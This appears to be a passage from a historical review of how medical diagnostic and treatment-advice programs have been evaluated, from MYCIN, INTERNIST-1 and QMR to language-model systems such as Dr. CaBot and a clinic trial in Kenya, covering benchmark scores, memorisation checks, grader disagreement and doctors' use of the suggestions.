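In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) assembled 7,102 CPCs published between 1923 and 2025 into a set of tests called CPC-Bench. The ten tasks include listing possible diagnoses, planning investigations, finding the source of a medical claim and interpreting images.

They also built a system called Dr. CaBot, named after Richard Cabot, who introduced the conferences to the journal. It uses a language model, which was OpenAI's o3 in most of the experiments. For each new case, it retrieves the expert discussions of two similar past cases as examples, and it can search about 1.6 million abstracts of medical articles. On text-only tasks, CaBot answered 81 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 76 per cent for o3 alone, 76 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and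 71 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. On tasks with images, CaBot scored 68 per cent, barely above the 67 per cent scored by o3 and Gemini.

In 1982 the case discussants clearly outperformed INTERNIST-1. Buckley and colleagues compared CaBot with modern discussants by giving five physicians pairs of written discussions, one by CaBot and one by the journal's expert. The physicians identified the source of a discussion correctly in 16 of 62 attempts, fewer than expected from guessing. They also graded the discussions of 22 cases, and rated CaBot higher for the quality of its differential diagnosis, its justification of each disease and its citations. The researchers had instructed CaBot to imitate the experts' style, so the identification test partly measured imitation. The grades are better evidence of quality, but they record the physicians' opinions of the arguments and do not show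 whether the conclusions were right.

An old objection to testing on published cases is that doctors have already worked them up. To address this, researchers in one experiment divided 377 cases into successive events, such as the months at home before admission, and asked the models for a new list of diagnoses after each. After the first event, o3 listed the correct diagnosis in 27 per cent of cases. By the fifth it had gained 28 percentage points, so about half of its success depended on later information. The older GPT-4o started at 24 per cent and gained only 15 points. Both models still received each new piece of evidence without having to ask for it.

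Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, mainly studied how doctors influence language models, but they first tested each model alone. They used 61 cases from the same series and ran each one 20 times because a model's answers vary. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, included the correct diagnosis in its list in 75.5 per cent of runs without its reasoning setting, which lets it work longer before answering, and in up to 82.5 per cent with more reasoning. It put the correct diagnosis first in 44 per cent of runs with minimal reasoning and 58 per cent with a little more.

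That last figure equals INTERNIST-1's score in 1982, but the two scores are not directly comparable. INTERNIST-1 had to find every major disease in each patient, while GPT-5 had to find one final diagnosis. However, INTERNIST-1 was tested only on cases that its knowledge base covered, and its developers had translated the findings for it. GPT-5 had neither advantage.

Results vary widely between models and specialties. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) tested models on blood diseases, including leukaemia that had returned after treatment. Each of its three sets of results covered 630 pairings of a model and a case, and 42 to 49 per cent of the diagnoses in each set were fully correct. In one set, average scores ranged from 28 per cent for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 73 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini.

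People marked the answers in 1982, but recent studies have thousands of answers and use another language model to mark them. The model that marked the diagnoses in CPC-Bench agreed with physicians 86 per cent of the time. That much disagreement matters little when one model is far ahead, but it could change the ranking of models that are only a few points apart.

### Whether the models had seen the answers

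A language model's training data may have included a published case and its solution, so a correct answer could come from memory. Miller and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing cases from 1969, which they could do because they knew exactly which cases they had used. The companies that make language models do not publish their training data, and Buckley and colleagues acknowledged that it might include some of the CPCs. Most of the 377 cases in their diagnostic task were published before o3's training data ended in May 2024.

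One way to check whether the models had memorized the cases is to compare their performance on cases published before and after their training data ended. Buckley and colleagues found similar performance on newer cases. Lopez and colleagues could make the comparison for 17 of their 21 model versions. None did significantly better on the older cases when working alone, and on average the models scored 0.8 percentage points higher on the newer ones. With only 61 cases to divide between the two groups, the comparison could have missed a modest advantage on older cases for any one model. But the models' scores did not fall sharply on the newer cases, as they should have if memory accounted for most of their success.

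Feldman and colleagues avoided the problem by using cases that, as far as they knew, nobody had published. They had received the cases more than 20 years earlier, had not used them to develop DXplain, and could not find them on the internet.

Buckley and colleagues also tested CaBot, this time with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, on 72 patients whose own doctors had been unable to diagnose them. The patients had applied to the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American research programme for rare conditions, and CaBot received only their referral letters. It correctly named the specific disease or gene for 46 of them and ranked it first for 35.

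The reference diagnoses were less certain than a pathologist's. For 46 of the 72 patients, the network had only suggested a diagnosis from the records, so CaBot was counted correct if it agreed with the network's leading hypothesis. Among the 26 patients whom the network had fully evaluated and diagnosed, CaBot named the disease or gene for 13. Some referral letters mentioned the eventual diagnosis. In a group of 26 letters that did not, CaBot named the specific disease or gene in eight and put the correct diagnosis first in six. That rate is much lower than on the published conferences, but extensive earlier investigation had found no answer for these patients.

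## What happened when doctors used diagnostic programs

Scores such as CaBot's measure a program working alone, not whether doctors diagnose better with it. That also depends on what doctors enter and how they interpret the program's answer. Miller considered the doctor the most important part of computer-assisted diagnosis and preferred to measure the doctor's performance. He thought a program succeeds only if it helps doctors do more than they can unaided.

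The two measures can differ widely. Suppose a doctor working alone names the right disease in 50 of 100 hard cases, and a program lists it in 60, including 20 that the doctor missed. If the doctor recognised the right disease on the program's list in all 20 and kept every earlier correct answer, the pair would solve 70 cases. If the doctor recognised it in only eight and gave up five correct diagnoses, the pair would solve 53.

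### QMR as a consultation service

In *Effect of a Computer-Assisted General Medicine Diagnostic Consultation Service* (1989), Bankowitz, McNeil and colleagues offered QMR consultations to doctors training in internal medicine at a university hospital. Over eight weeks they found 31 suitable cases. The doctors listed their possible diagnoses before and after each consultation and filled in a questionnaire.

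The consultation added a diagnosis to the original list in 14 cases and reordered the list in another seven. It led the doctors to rule out a diagnosis in eight cases. They planned an extra laboratory test in ten cases and dropped a test in one. They rated the service educational in 81 per cent of cases and helpful for managing the patient in the same proportion.

These figures show that QMR influenced doctors who were caring for real patients, which few evaluations of the time tried to measure. But they don't show whether the doctors' changes of mind were for the better. The ten extra tests were worthwhile only if some of them revealed something, and a doctor can find a consultation instructive even when its suggestions are wrong.

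### Iliad and QMR with 216 participants

*Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation* (Friedman, Elstein and Wolf, 1999), a larger study, compared participants' answers with known diagnoses. It took place at three American academic medical centres that had not helped to develop QMR or Iliad, the two programs tested. The 216 participants were divided equally among faculty physicians, senior residents (hospital doctors well into their specialist training) and fourth-year medical students. Half of each group used QMR and half used Iliad.

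After training, each participant worked through nine of 36 difficult cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed up to six diagnoses, consulted the program and then made a new list. The correct diagnosis was on 39.5 per cent of the lists before consultation and 45.4 per cent afterwards. The table shows the number of cases behind those percentages, excluding those of one participant whose data the researchers lost.

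| Correct diagnosis | On the list after | Not on the list after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list before | 647 | 117 | 764 |
| Not on the list before | 232 | 939 | 1,171 |
| **Total** | **879** | **1,056** | **1,935** |

The participants added 232 of the diagnoses they had missed, or about one in five. They also dropped 117 correct diagnoses, which cancelled half of the gain. The limit of six diagnoses may explain some of the losses, since anyone with a full list had to remove one disease to add another.

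Students gained the most. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues, 2014) gives figures for the 144 qualified doctors alone, whose accuracy rose from 46.4 to 50.8 per cent with a program. By subtraction, the students' accuracy rose from about 26 to about 35 per cent, which was still lower than that of the doctors without a program.

The study had no group that reconsidered each case without a program, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking twice. Friedman and colleagues also scored the quality of each list, which improved by 0.45 standard deviations with QMR but only 0.20 with Iliad, even though QMR covered fewer diseases (623 to Iliad's 920). A second look should have helped both groups about equally, so QMR probably had some effect of its own.

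In *Effects of a decision support system on physicians' diagnostic performance* (1999), Berner, Maisiak and Cobbs examined how the quality of QMR's output affected its users. They recruited 108 doctors from across the United States, mostly internists and family physicians, and got usable data from 107. The written cases came in three sets of eight, which differed in difficulty and in how well QMR could be expected to handle them.

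The doctors did better on the easier cases and on those for which QMR could supply better information. They were also more likely to choose the correct diagnosis when QMR displayed it, even among irrelevant suggestions. Berner and colleagues took this as evidence that QMR had reminded doctors of the right disease. That is plausible, but nobody in the study diagnosed the cases without QMR. A patient with distinctive findings is easier for both a program and a doctor to diagnose, so both could succeed on the same cases even if the program didn't help the doctor.

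### Abdominal pain in hospital emergency departments

Doctors made much larger gains with de Dombal's probabilistic program for sudden abdominal pain. De Dombal and colleagues first compared it with doctors on 304 patients arriving at a hospital in Leeds. In *Computer-aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (1972), they reported that the program was right in 91.8 per cent of cases and the most senior doctor to see each patient in 79.6 per cent. The group later reported that the doctors' own diagnoses improved during the trial and slipped back after it ended.

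Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986) then tested the system in eight centres, with more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. They compared a period with the computer to an earlier period without it. The accuracy of the doctors' initial diagnoses rose from 45.6 to 65.3 per cent. Among patients with appendicitis, the share whose appendix had burst fell from 23.7 to 11.5 per cent, which suggests surgeons operated sooner on those who needed it.

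A gain of almost 20 percentage points is more than four times what qualified doctors achieved with Iliad and QMR. But besides receiving the computer's opinion, the doctors who made this gain recorded each patient's history and examination on a standard form and received feedback on how their diagnoses had turned out. Critics attributed much of the improvement to the forms and the feedback.

The criticism is reasonable. A form with spaces for where the pain began and whether it has moved makes an inexperienced doctor find out, and regular feedback shows doctors which mistakes they keep making. The improvement in the Leeds doctors' own diagnoses also supports the criticism. Comparing two periods measures only the combined effect of everything that changed between them, so it cannot show how much the computer's probabilities added. This mattered to hospitals deciding what to buy, because a paper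 form cost far less than a computer.

The narrow field also made the system easier to use. Every patient had the same main complaint, so one form could cover the relevant questions. No single form could do this for all of internal medicine, so users of a program that broad had to decide which of several thousand findings to enter.

### Different entries for the same patient

Two doctors reading the same case often select different findings. Ramnarayan, Roberts and colleagues (2006) had a good chance to observe this in *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system*, a study of Isabel, then a web-based program for children's illnesses. Users could describe a case in ordinary prose, without learning a special vocabulary, and Isabel returned ten unranked suggestions.

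The 76 participants ranged from medical students to consultants, the most senior hospital doctors in Britain. Each received up to 12 written cases from a set of 24 that included easy and difficult ones. For each case, they summarised it for Isabel in their own words, recorded the diagnoses, tests and treatments they would consider, and only then saw its suggestions. They could then change their plans but not reread the case, which reduced the benefit of simply thinking again.

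The suggestions depended on the summary, so participants working on the same case could receive different lists. The paper prints five users' summaries of one case to show how much they varied. In an earlier test of Isabel alone, one of its developers had entered the key findings, and the suggestions included the final diagnosis in 95 per cent of cases. An ordinary user who leaves out an important symptom may not get the same result.

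A doctor's existing theory can also influence what they enter into the program. Kostopoulou and colleagues pointed out that once doctors have formed their first hypotheses, they may not check for facts that would count against their preferred one, or may treat an abnormal result as normal because it does not fit. The program then receives a description that already favours the doctor's theory, and is likely to produce a diagnosis that matches it. Similarly, Lopez and colleagues found that clinicians' input could steer a language model towards harmful recommendations as well as accurate ones.

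### Useful suggestions that doctors passed over

A list that contains the right diagnosis helps only if the doctor recognises it. In one case in the Isabel study, two experts considered it essential to think of meningitis or encephalitis, which are infections around or in the brain, in a sick child. One participant left these out of the initial plan and did not change it after Isabel suggested them.

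Ramnarayan and colleagues counted a case as an error if the participant left out any diagnosis that the experts considered important for the patient's safety. After participants used Isabel, their average fell from 5.5 errors to 5.0, or about half of the roughly ten cases each completed. Participants were prompted by Isabel to add at least one important diagnosis in one case in eight and an important test in one in ten. Errors fell by less than this because a case still counted as an error if the participant added one important diagnosis but missed another.

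Kostopoulou and colleagues cite a similar result for adult medicine, in which 39 doctors averaged 5.06 errors on 12 cases unaided and 4.61 with Isabel. In the paediatric study, the improvement was small even though some authors came from the company that owned Isabel and the doctors were registered users of the program, who were perhaps readier than most to take its advice.

Doctors have good reason to be selective about a program's suggestions. In the 1994 comparison of four programs, the experts considered most of the suggestions irrelevant, and a doctor who investigated them all would order many needless tests. But a doctor who has missed a diagnosis may lack the knowledge to see why it belongs on the list. In the study of Iliad and QMR, 117 correct diagnoses disappeared from participants' lists, which suggests that plausible but wrong suggestions can also displace a sound judgement.

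### Giving the suggestions earlier

Kostopoulou and colleagues suspected that most programs gave their advice too late, after the doctor had settled on an explanation. They tested this with 297 British general practitioners (GPs), who each diagnosed nine simulated patients with chest pain, abdominal pain or breathlessness. In every case, a disease more common than the correct one could explain some of the symptoms, so a doctor might, for example, mistake ovarian cancer for irritable bowel syndrome.

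The researchers assigned the GPs at random to three groups. One group worked unaided. The early group saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking any questions. The late group gave a diagnosis first and then saw a list of the possible diagnoses that their questions had not yet excluded. The suggestions came from DXplain, which had received only the patient's background and main complaint. Two GPs checked that each list was suitable for British general practice.

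| Group | Correct diagnoses | Odds of a correct diagnosis compared with no help (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 63% | |
| Early suggestions | 69% | 1.31 (1.03 to 1.66) |
| Late suggestions | 65% | 1.10 (0.88 to 1.37) |

Early suggestions raised the share of correct diagnoses by six percentage points, or about one more correct diagnosis for every 17 patients like these. The improvement was statistically significant, and the doctors did not take longer or ask more questions. The late group's result was not clearly different from that of doctors who had no help. But the confidence intervals for early and late suggestions overlap considerably, so the trial is stronger evidence that early suggestions help than that they work better than late ones.

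The conditions favoured the program. The early list stayed on the screen for at least 20 seconds, and the GPs had to confirm that they had read it. It contained an average of 17 diagnoses, always including the correct one. Even so, the early group chose a wrong diagnosis in 31 per cent of cases. Forgetting to consider a disease can therefore explain only part of diagnostic error. In those cases, the GPs had the correct diagnosis on their list but judged another more likely, or did not ask the questions that would have distinguished the two.

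### Time, and knowing when to ask

According to Ramnarayan and colleagues, entering a case into the older expert systems often took more than 15 minutes. In their study, Isabel added a median of one minute per case. If time had been the main obstacle to using diagnostic programs, doctors should have used Isabel often.

Doctors seldom used diagnostic programs. *Diagnostic omission errors in acute paediatric practice*, a 2006 study, followed junior doctors who could use Isabel while treating children in everyday practice. Kostopoulou and colleagues report that the doctors sought and examined its advice only about 2 per cent of the time. In the simulations, by contrast, the website had shown its suggestions for every case.

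Ramnarayan and colleagues cite evidence that how hard a doctor finds a case does not match how well the doctor handles it, so the doctors could not have relied on their own sense of difficulty to choose which children needed a computer's opinion. Using the program for only 2 per cent of children would have been reasonable if the doctors had reliably chosen the right ones, but a doctor who is confidently wrong has no reason to open it. Kostopoulou and colleagues therefore wanted suggestions to appear automatically, based on the patient's electronic record, before the doctor had formed a view.

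### Isabel in four Swiss emergency departments

By 2016, researchers had published dozens of studies of diagnostic programs, but few showed what happened to patients. *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators* combined the results of 36 of them. On average, the programs listed the correct diagnosis in 70 per cent of cases, but doctors' diagnoses improved only slightly when they revised them after consulting a program. Many of the studies also had a high risk of bias, for example in how the researchers selected cases.

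Hautz, Marcin and colleagues, a Swiss group, planned a more demanding test. Their 2025 paper, *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses*, describes a randomised trial of a newer version of Isabel in four emergency departments. In this crossover trial, each department alternated between periods with and without the program and could be compared with itself. This prevents a permanent difference between hospitals from being mistaken for an effect of the program.

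About 1,200 adults took part, all with non-specific complaints, for which a list of possible diagnoses should be most useful. Swissinfo reported that 18 per cent of patients in each group had problems with the quality of their diagnosis over two weeks, so Isabel had no measurable advantage.

If the groups were of roughly equal size, a simple calculation gives a margin of error of about four percentage points in either direction. The trial could therefore have missed a small benefit, but probably not a reduction from 18 to 12 per cent. The result also suggests that a high accuracy score does not guarantee a benefit in practice, because Isabel had the best average score of any program in the 2016 review.

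The trial's published plan, *Effects of a computerised diagnostic decision support tool on diagnostic quality*, also raised the possibility that a doctor who has just checked a computer would feel less need to ask a colleague. Emergency doctors often consult one another, which improves their diagnoses considerably, so a program could give good advice and still leave patients no better off.

### Doctors with language models

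Language models removed some of the old obstacles by letting doctors describe a patient in ordinary sentences and ask follow-up questions. In 2024, Goh and colleagues published an early randomised trial, *Large language model influence on diagnostic reasoning*. The trial gave 50 doctors up to an hour to work through as many as six written cases. All could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use a language model.

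Graders marked each answer without knowing which group the doctor belonged to. They gave credit for the list of diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model did not save a significant amount of time either. Doctors took an average of 519 seconds per case with it and 565 without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

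When the researchers gave the same cases to the model alone, it scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who had only the usual sources. The doctors with access to it therefore got little of the benefit it could have given them. Much stronger models have since appeared, but the trial shows that a gap between a program's accuracy and its user's remained even after programs stopped requiring special vocabularies and long data entry.

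Less experienced users may benefit more, as they did in the study of Iliad and QMR. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026) reported an improvement in a randomised trial with students.

### A trial with 9,691 patients in Kenya

Studies that use written cases cannot measure whether patients recover. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a language model in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. The users were clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care because doctors are scarce. The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without the model, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

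The model was part of the electronic medical record. It generated advice automatically as officers wrote their notes, so they did not have to decide to consult it or enter anything twice. They could ignore the advice. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, and the model cost about four US cents per patient.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 per cent) in the group with the model and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 per cent) in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the model, but the confidence interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher, so the difference was not statistically significant.

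The raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 329 of 353 patients saw an officer who had the model; at another, 585 of 675 saw an officer without it. If patients at some clinics were more likely to do badly, the raw totals would partly reflect where patients were treated.

Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the model prevented five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 prevented to one caused. They concluded that any benefit was probably modest. That is right in absolute terms, but treatment failed in only about 20 per 1,000 patients, so five fewer failures would be a substantial relative reduction. The trial could neither confirm nor rule out an effect of that size.

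The officers' records did improve. When experts reviewed 2,000 consultations, the odds that they found an appropriate diagnosis in the notes were about 1.7 times as high for officers with the model, and the same was true of an appropriate treatment plan. But these ratings depended on what officers had written, and a tool that comments on notes may improve the notes more than the care. The trial found no clear difference in correct antibiotic use or in how often officers diagnosed high blood pressure in adults or malnutrition in children. Officers without the model identified slightly more people at risk of type 2 diabetes.

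The researchers also studied how officers responded to the model's most serious warnings, called red alerts. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of them and rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 716 cases. At least 634 of those must have involved advice that the panel considered sound, so the main problem was probably that officers disregarded good advice, as users of the older programs had done.

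The trial found no sign that the model had harmed anyone. Independent reviewers attributed none of the six deaths and 27 hospital admissions to it. But deaths and admissions were too rare to compare reliably, and simulations after the trial indicated that detecting a modest difference would require more than 100,000 patients.

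## How treatment advice was tested

The language model in the Kenyan clinics commented on treatment as well as diagnosis, and researchers counted the patients in its trial whose treatment failed. Researchers did not always test early treatment-advice programs so strictly. MYCIN, the best known, never entered routine use, and its builders tested it by asking specialists whether they approved of its advice. Simpler programs reached clinics sooner. By 1976 a program that reminded doctors about overdue tests and drug side effects had gone through a controlled trial, because researchers could measure its effect by counting what doctors ordered.

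### Specialists as the standard

MYCIN often had to recommend antibiotics before the laboratory had identified the bacterium. In *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter of their book on the MYCIN project, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984) considered two objective ways to grade such advice and rejected both.

One way to test MYCIN's advice was to check it against the organism that the laboratory eventually grew. But suppose MYCIN chose drugs against four likely bacteria, and the culture grew a fifth, one too rare for any specialist to have expected. The drugs would not treat that organism, but the advice was reasonable when MYCIN gave it. Another way was to see whether the patient recovered. But some patients with severe infections die despite the best treatment, and others improve on the wrong drug. The researchers testing MYCIN therefore counted it as correct when it agreed with the experts,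 even if both turned out to be wrong.

MYCIN's score depended on which specialists judged its advice, how far they agreed with one another, and whether they knew the advice came from a computer. INTERNIST-1's 1982 test, by contrast, relied mainly on pathologists' findings, which were not affected by anyone's opinion of the program.

### Two studies with a score of 75 per cent

For his 1974 doctoral thesis, Edward Shortliffe asked five infectious-disease doctors at Stanford to review MYCIN's advice on 15 patients with bacteria in the blood. Each doctor ran one case through the program and read printouts of the other 14. MYCIN's approval rating was just under 75 per cent.

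The doctors complained that they could not get a feel for a patient from a printout of questions and answers. They also seemed to hold the program to a different and perhaps stricter standard than they would a human consultant. Critics pointed out that the judges worked in the same place as the program's builders, although prescribing habits and bacterial drug resistance vary by region.

In the mid-1970s the group tested MYCIN again with ten specialists, half of them from outside Stanford. It gave them copies of the patients' charts and a small fee, but some still took more than a year to return their forms. MYCIN's knowledge of these infections had improved considerably since the first study, yet its approval rating was again about 75 per cent.

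The group had wanted a majority of experts to approve of MYCIN's advice in at least 90 per cent of cases before any clinic used it. Nobody had measured how often specialists approved of one another's advice, so neither study could show whether the program fell short or the target was too high. The judges still knew they were assessing a computer. One commented that it lacked "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is", though a human consultant who saw only the chart would have had the same limitation.

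### Ten patients with meningitis

The third study mixed the computer's prescriptions with those of human prescribers and concealed which were which. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, used the records of ten patients with meningitis. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose difficult cases from a county hospital. The cases had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis, with at most three viral cases.

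The researchers ran MYCIN on a written summary of each case and gave the same summaries to eight people: five members of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty, a specialist in training (the fellow), a senior resident and a medical student. The eight could consult any reference work and take as long as they liked. Counting MYCIN's advice and the treatment the county hospital had given, the researchers had ten prescriptions for each patient.

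Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on the treatment of meningitis, then judged the prescriptions. For each patient, they wrote down their own choice of drugs, then rated the ten prescriptions as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable. The prescriptions arrived in random order and a standard format, and the specialists did not know that one prescriber was a computer. In the table, the first two ratings count as acceptable.

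| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases in which most judges accepted the treatment, out of 10 | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
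| Faculty member 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty member 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN had the highest share of acceptable ratings, and the five faculty members averaged 55.5 per cent. Yu and colleagues reported a statistically significant difference among the ten prescribers as a group. Judging from their figures, any two prescribers had to differ by about 28 percentage points for that difference alone to be significant. MYCIN was therefore clearly better than the student, but its lead over each of the qualified doctors could have been due to chance. When measured by the number of cases in which most judges accepted the treatment, MYCIN only tied with the treatment the patients had actually received.

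Its approval was no higher than in the earlier studies, where a majority of evaluators had approved its advice in about 75 per cent of cases. The comparison is loose because the patients and the disease were different, but hiding which advice came from the computer did not obviously improve its score. The new finding was that the human experts scored poorly.

The last column of the table is based on the organism eventually identified, a standard the group had rejected as its main measure. Five of the seven failures involved the same patient, who had tuberculous meningitis. MYCIN had prescribed drugs against tuberculosis, and two of the eight judges marked even that as unacceptable. The treatment actually given never missed an organism either, but the county hospital's doctors achieved this by prescribing two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases. In six of those eight, one drug or none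 would have been enough. Doctors who prescribe too much can therefore do well on a count of missed organisms while exposing patients to side effects, which was a good reason to ask for the specialists' opinion as well.

### How often the specialists disagreed

The judges' opinions were less reliable than the table suggests. In one case, MYCIN and four of the eight judges prescribed penicillin alone for meningitis caused by the meningococcus bacterium. The other four judges had added a second drug, chloramphenicol, and rejected MYCIN's choice, so MYCIN did not win a majority even though half the panel had prescribed the same treatment.

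Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group, reanalysed the ratings in 1979, and Buchanan and Shortliffe reported the results. Across all possible pairs of the specialist judges, the two agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable 59 per cent of the time. That was only slightly better than chance, since two people accepting prescriptions at random at the judges' overall rate of 53.5 per cent would have agreed about 50 per cent of the time.

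Letsinger found no simple cause for the disagreement. It was not concentrated on a few patients or prescribers. Some judges were more lenient than others, but this did not explain who disagreed with whom, and there were only faint signs of rival schools of thought. The judges also contradicted themselves in 37 of the 800 ratings. They rejected a treatment identical to their own 15 times and gave identical treatments different ratings 22 times. In some of these cases they had probably reacted to the dose, which the researchers had printed on the form but asked them to ignore.

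The ten prescriptions for a patient usually contained only about four different treatments, and most of the judges' own choices matched one of them. Letsinger could therefore score each judge by the ratings of the other seven. The judges averaged 70 per cent, and four of the eight scored higher than MYCIN. The judges may have had an advantage, since they could look at the ten prescriptions before choosing their own treatments. Their average was still far below the 90 per cent that the group had once demanded of its program.

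The judges disagreed so much that the study could place MYCIN within the range of expert practice but not determine where in that range it fell. The sample was also small. Yu and colleagues explained that they used only ten patients because they could not ask busy specialists to rate more than 100 prescriptions.

### What remained untested

Yu and colleagues acknowledged that they had not examined whether doctors would accept MYCIN, what it would cost or how it would affect patients. Buchanan and Shortliffe later set out nine stages in the development of an expert system. The fourth was a structured test of the system's decisions, and the fifth tested whether the intended users would accept it. The next two were a long period of service in one place and studies of its usefulness on a large scale. MYCIN had completed the fourth stage, which few other expert systems had reached, and essentially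 none had been formally tested for user acceptance.

The stages came in this order so that, if doctors refused to use a program whose decisions experts had already approved, its builders could look for the fault elsewhere, such as in its wording or the time it took.

The Stanford group applied these lessons to ONCOCIN, a program that advised on chemotherapy for cancer patients. ONCOCIN drew on MYCIN's methods of storing knowledge, which the group revised extensively to remove the obstacles that had kept MYCIN out of hospitals. Its evaluations were nearing completion when Buchanan and Shortliffe wrote their guidelines for judging such programs in 1984, so they had no results to report for it.

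### McDonald's reminders

Clement McDonald, a physician in Indiana, used the computer for a much narrower task. In *Use of a Computer to Detect and Respond to Clinical Events* (McDonald, 1976), a randomised study in a diabetes clinic, the program applied rules to patients' computerised records. It suggested a new test when a patient was taking a drug that required regular tests and the last one was too old, and a specific change in treatment when an abnormal result called for one.

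McDonald (1976), in *Protocol-based computer reminders, the quality of care and the non-perfectability of man*, extended this to a general medical clinic. According to Tang's 1999 commentary, *Postscript on the Non-Perfectibility of Man*, there were 390 protocols, and the computer printed its suggestions on a report and on the form the doctor filled in during the visit. These could be to ask about a symptom, order a test, or start or change a treatment. Most protocols dealt with conditions treated with drugs, such as high blood pressure, or with the harmful effects of drugs, such as liver damage.

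One group of doctors in training worked with the reminders for about two months while another worked without them, and then the groups switched. Researchers read the completed forms to see whether the doctors had acted on each event that met a protocol's conditions. The doctors responded to 51 per cent of 327 events with reminders and 22 per cent of 385 events without them.

First-year and third-year trainees benefited about equally from the reminders, so the problem was probably not inexperience. The order of the periods with and without reminders also made no significant difference. If the reminders had taught the doctors something lasting, those who had them first should have kept doing well after losing them. McDonald concluded that many of the errors came from human limits in processing data, rather than from faults that training could correct.

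A follow-up experiment supports this. In *Physician response to computer reminders* (1980), McDonald, Wilson and McCabe added references to medical articles to some of the reminders and kept copies of the articles nearby. The references did not make doctors significantly more likely to act on the reminders, and did not prompt them to read the articles. The doctors apparently did not need persuading that the advice was right.

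McDonald's trial was stricter than MYCIN's evaluation in that it had a control group and measured what doctors did for real patients. But it took the protocols as correct and counted agreement with them as success, which made it more lenient than MYCIN's evaluation, where judges had to assess whether the advice was correct. The trial also did not measure whether the extra tests and changes in treatment improved patients' health.

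McDonald's group later ran a larger trial, which lasted two years and used 1,490 rules. They randomly assigned practitioners to work with or without reminders (McDonald, Hui and colleagues, 1984, *Reminders to Physicians from an Introspective Computer Medical Record*). Tang listed the trial among the studies in which computer advice had proved highly effective.

Later reviews found smaller effects than the 1976 trial. According to *Effectiveness of electronic point-of-care reminders versus monthly feedback*, a more recent trial in primary care, a Cochrane review found that electronic reminders improved adherence to recommended care by a median of 4.2 per cent, whereas McDonald's doctors had improved by 29 percentage points. Another review reported an overall odds ratio of 1.79 in favour of reminders, compared with about 3.7 from the 1976 figures. McDonald may have chosen tasks that doctors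 were especially likely to forget, and doctors who see many computer messages may pay less attention to each one.

### Alerts in a Utah hospital

The HELP computer system had been in clinical use at LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City since 1975. It combined laboratory results, drug orders, surgical schedules and other records, so its advice programs could work without a doctor typing in the case. In *Decision Support in Medicine*, Haug, Gardner and colleagues (1994) reviewed what their group had learned from HELP.

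One program watched for dangerous laboratory results, such as very low potassium. At first it set off a flashing yellow light on the ward, but the nurses preferred a message that appeared when anyone looked up the patient's results. Haug and colleagues compared patients before and after the program's introduction. The average time patients spent with a life-threatening level of sodium, potassium or glucose fell from 30.4 to 15.7 hours. Among these patients, 6 of 61 died before the change and 8 of 54 after it, too few deaths to show an effect.

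Another program reminded doctors to order antibiotics before surgery. Antibiotics prevent wound infections best if patients receive them in the two hours before the first incision, but busy doctors often forgot to order them in time. The computer identified patients whose type of operation called for antibiotics and printed a sticker for their charts. The researchers compared six months in 1985, without the stickers, with the same six months in 1986, when the stickers were in use.

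| Timing of antibiotics | 1985: patients | 1985: wound infections | 1986: patients | 1986: wound infections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 2 hours before incision | 193 | 7 | 176 | 4 |
| Within 2 hours before incision | 638 | 5 | 1,070 | 7 |
| After incision | 445 | 12 | 247 | 3 |
| None given | 345 | 4 | 337 | 2 |
| **Total** | **1,621** | **28** | **1,830** | **16** |

The share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 40 to 58 per cent, and the infection rate fell by half. Haug and colleagues attributed the fall to better timing. They also noted that infections did not change significantly among patients for whom the computer did not recommend antibiotics, which is evidence against a general improvement in the hospital's surgery as the cause.

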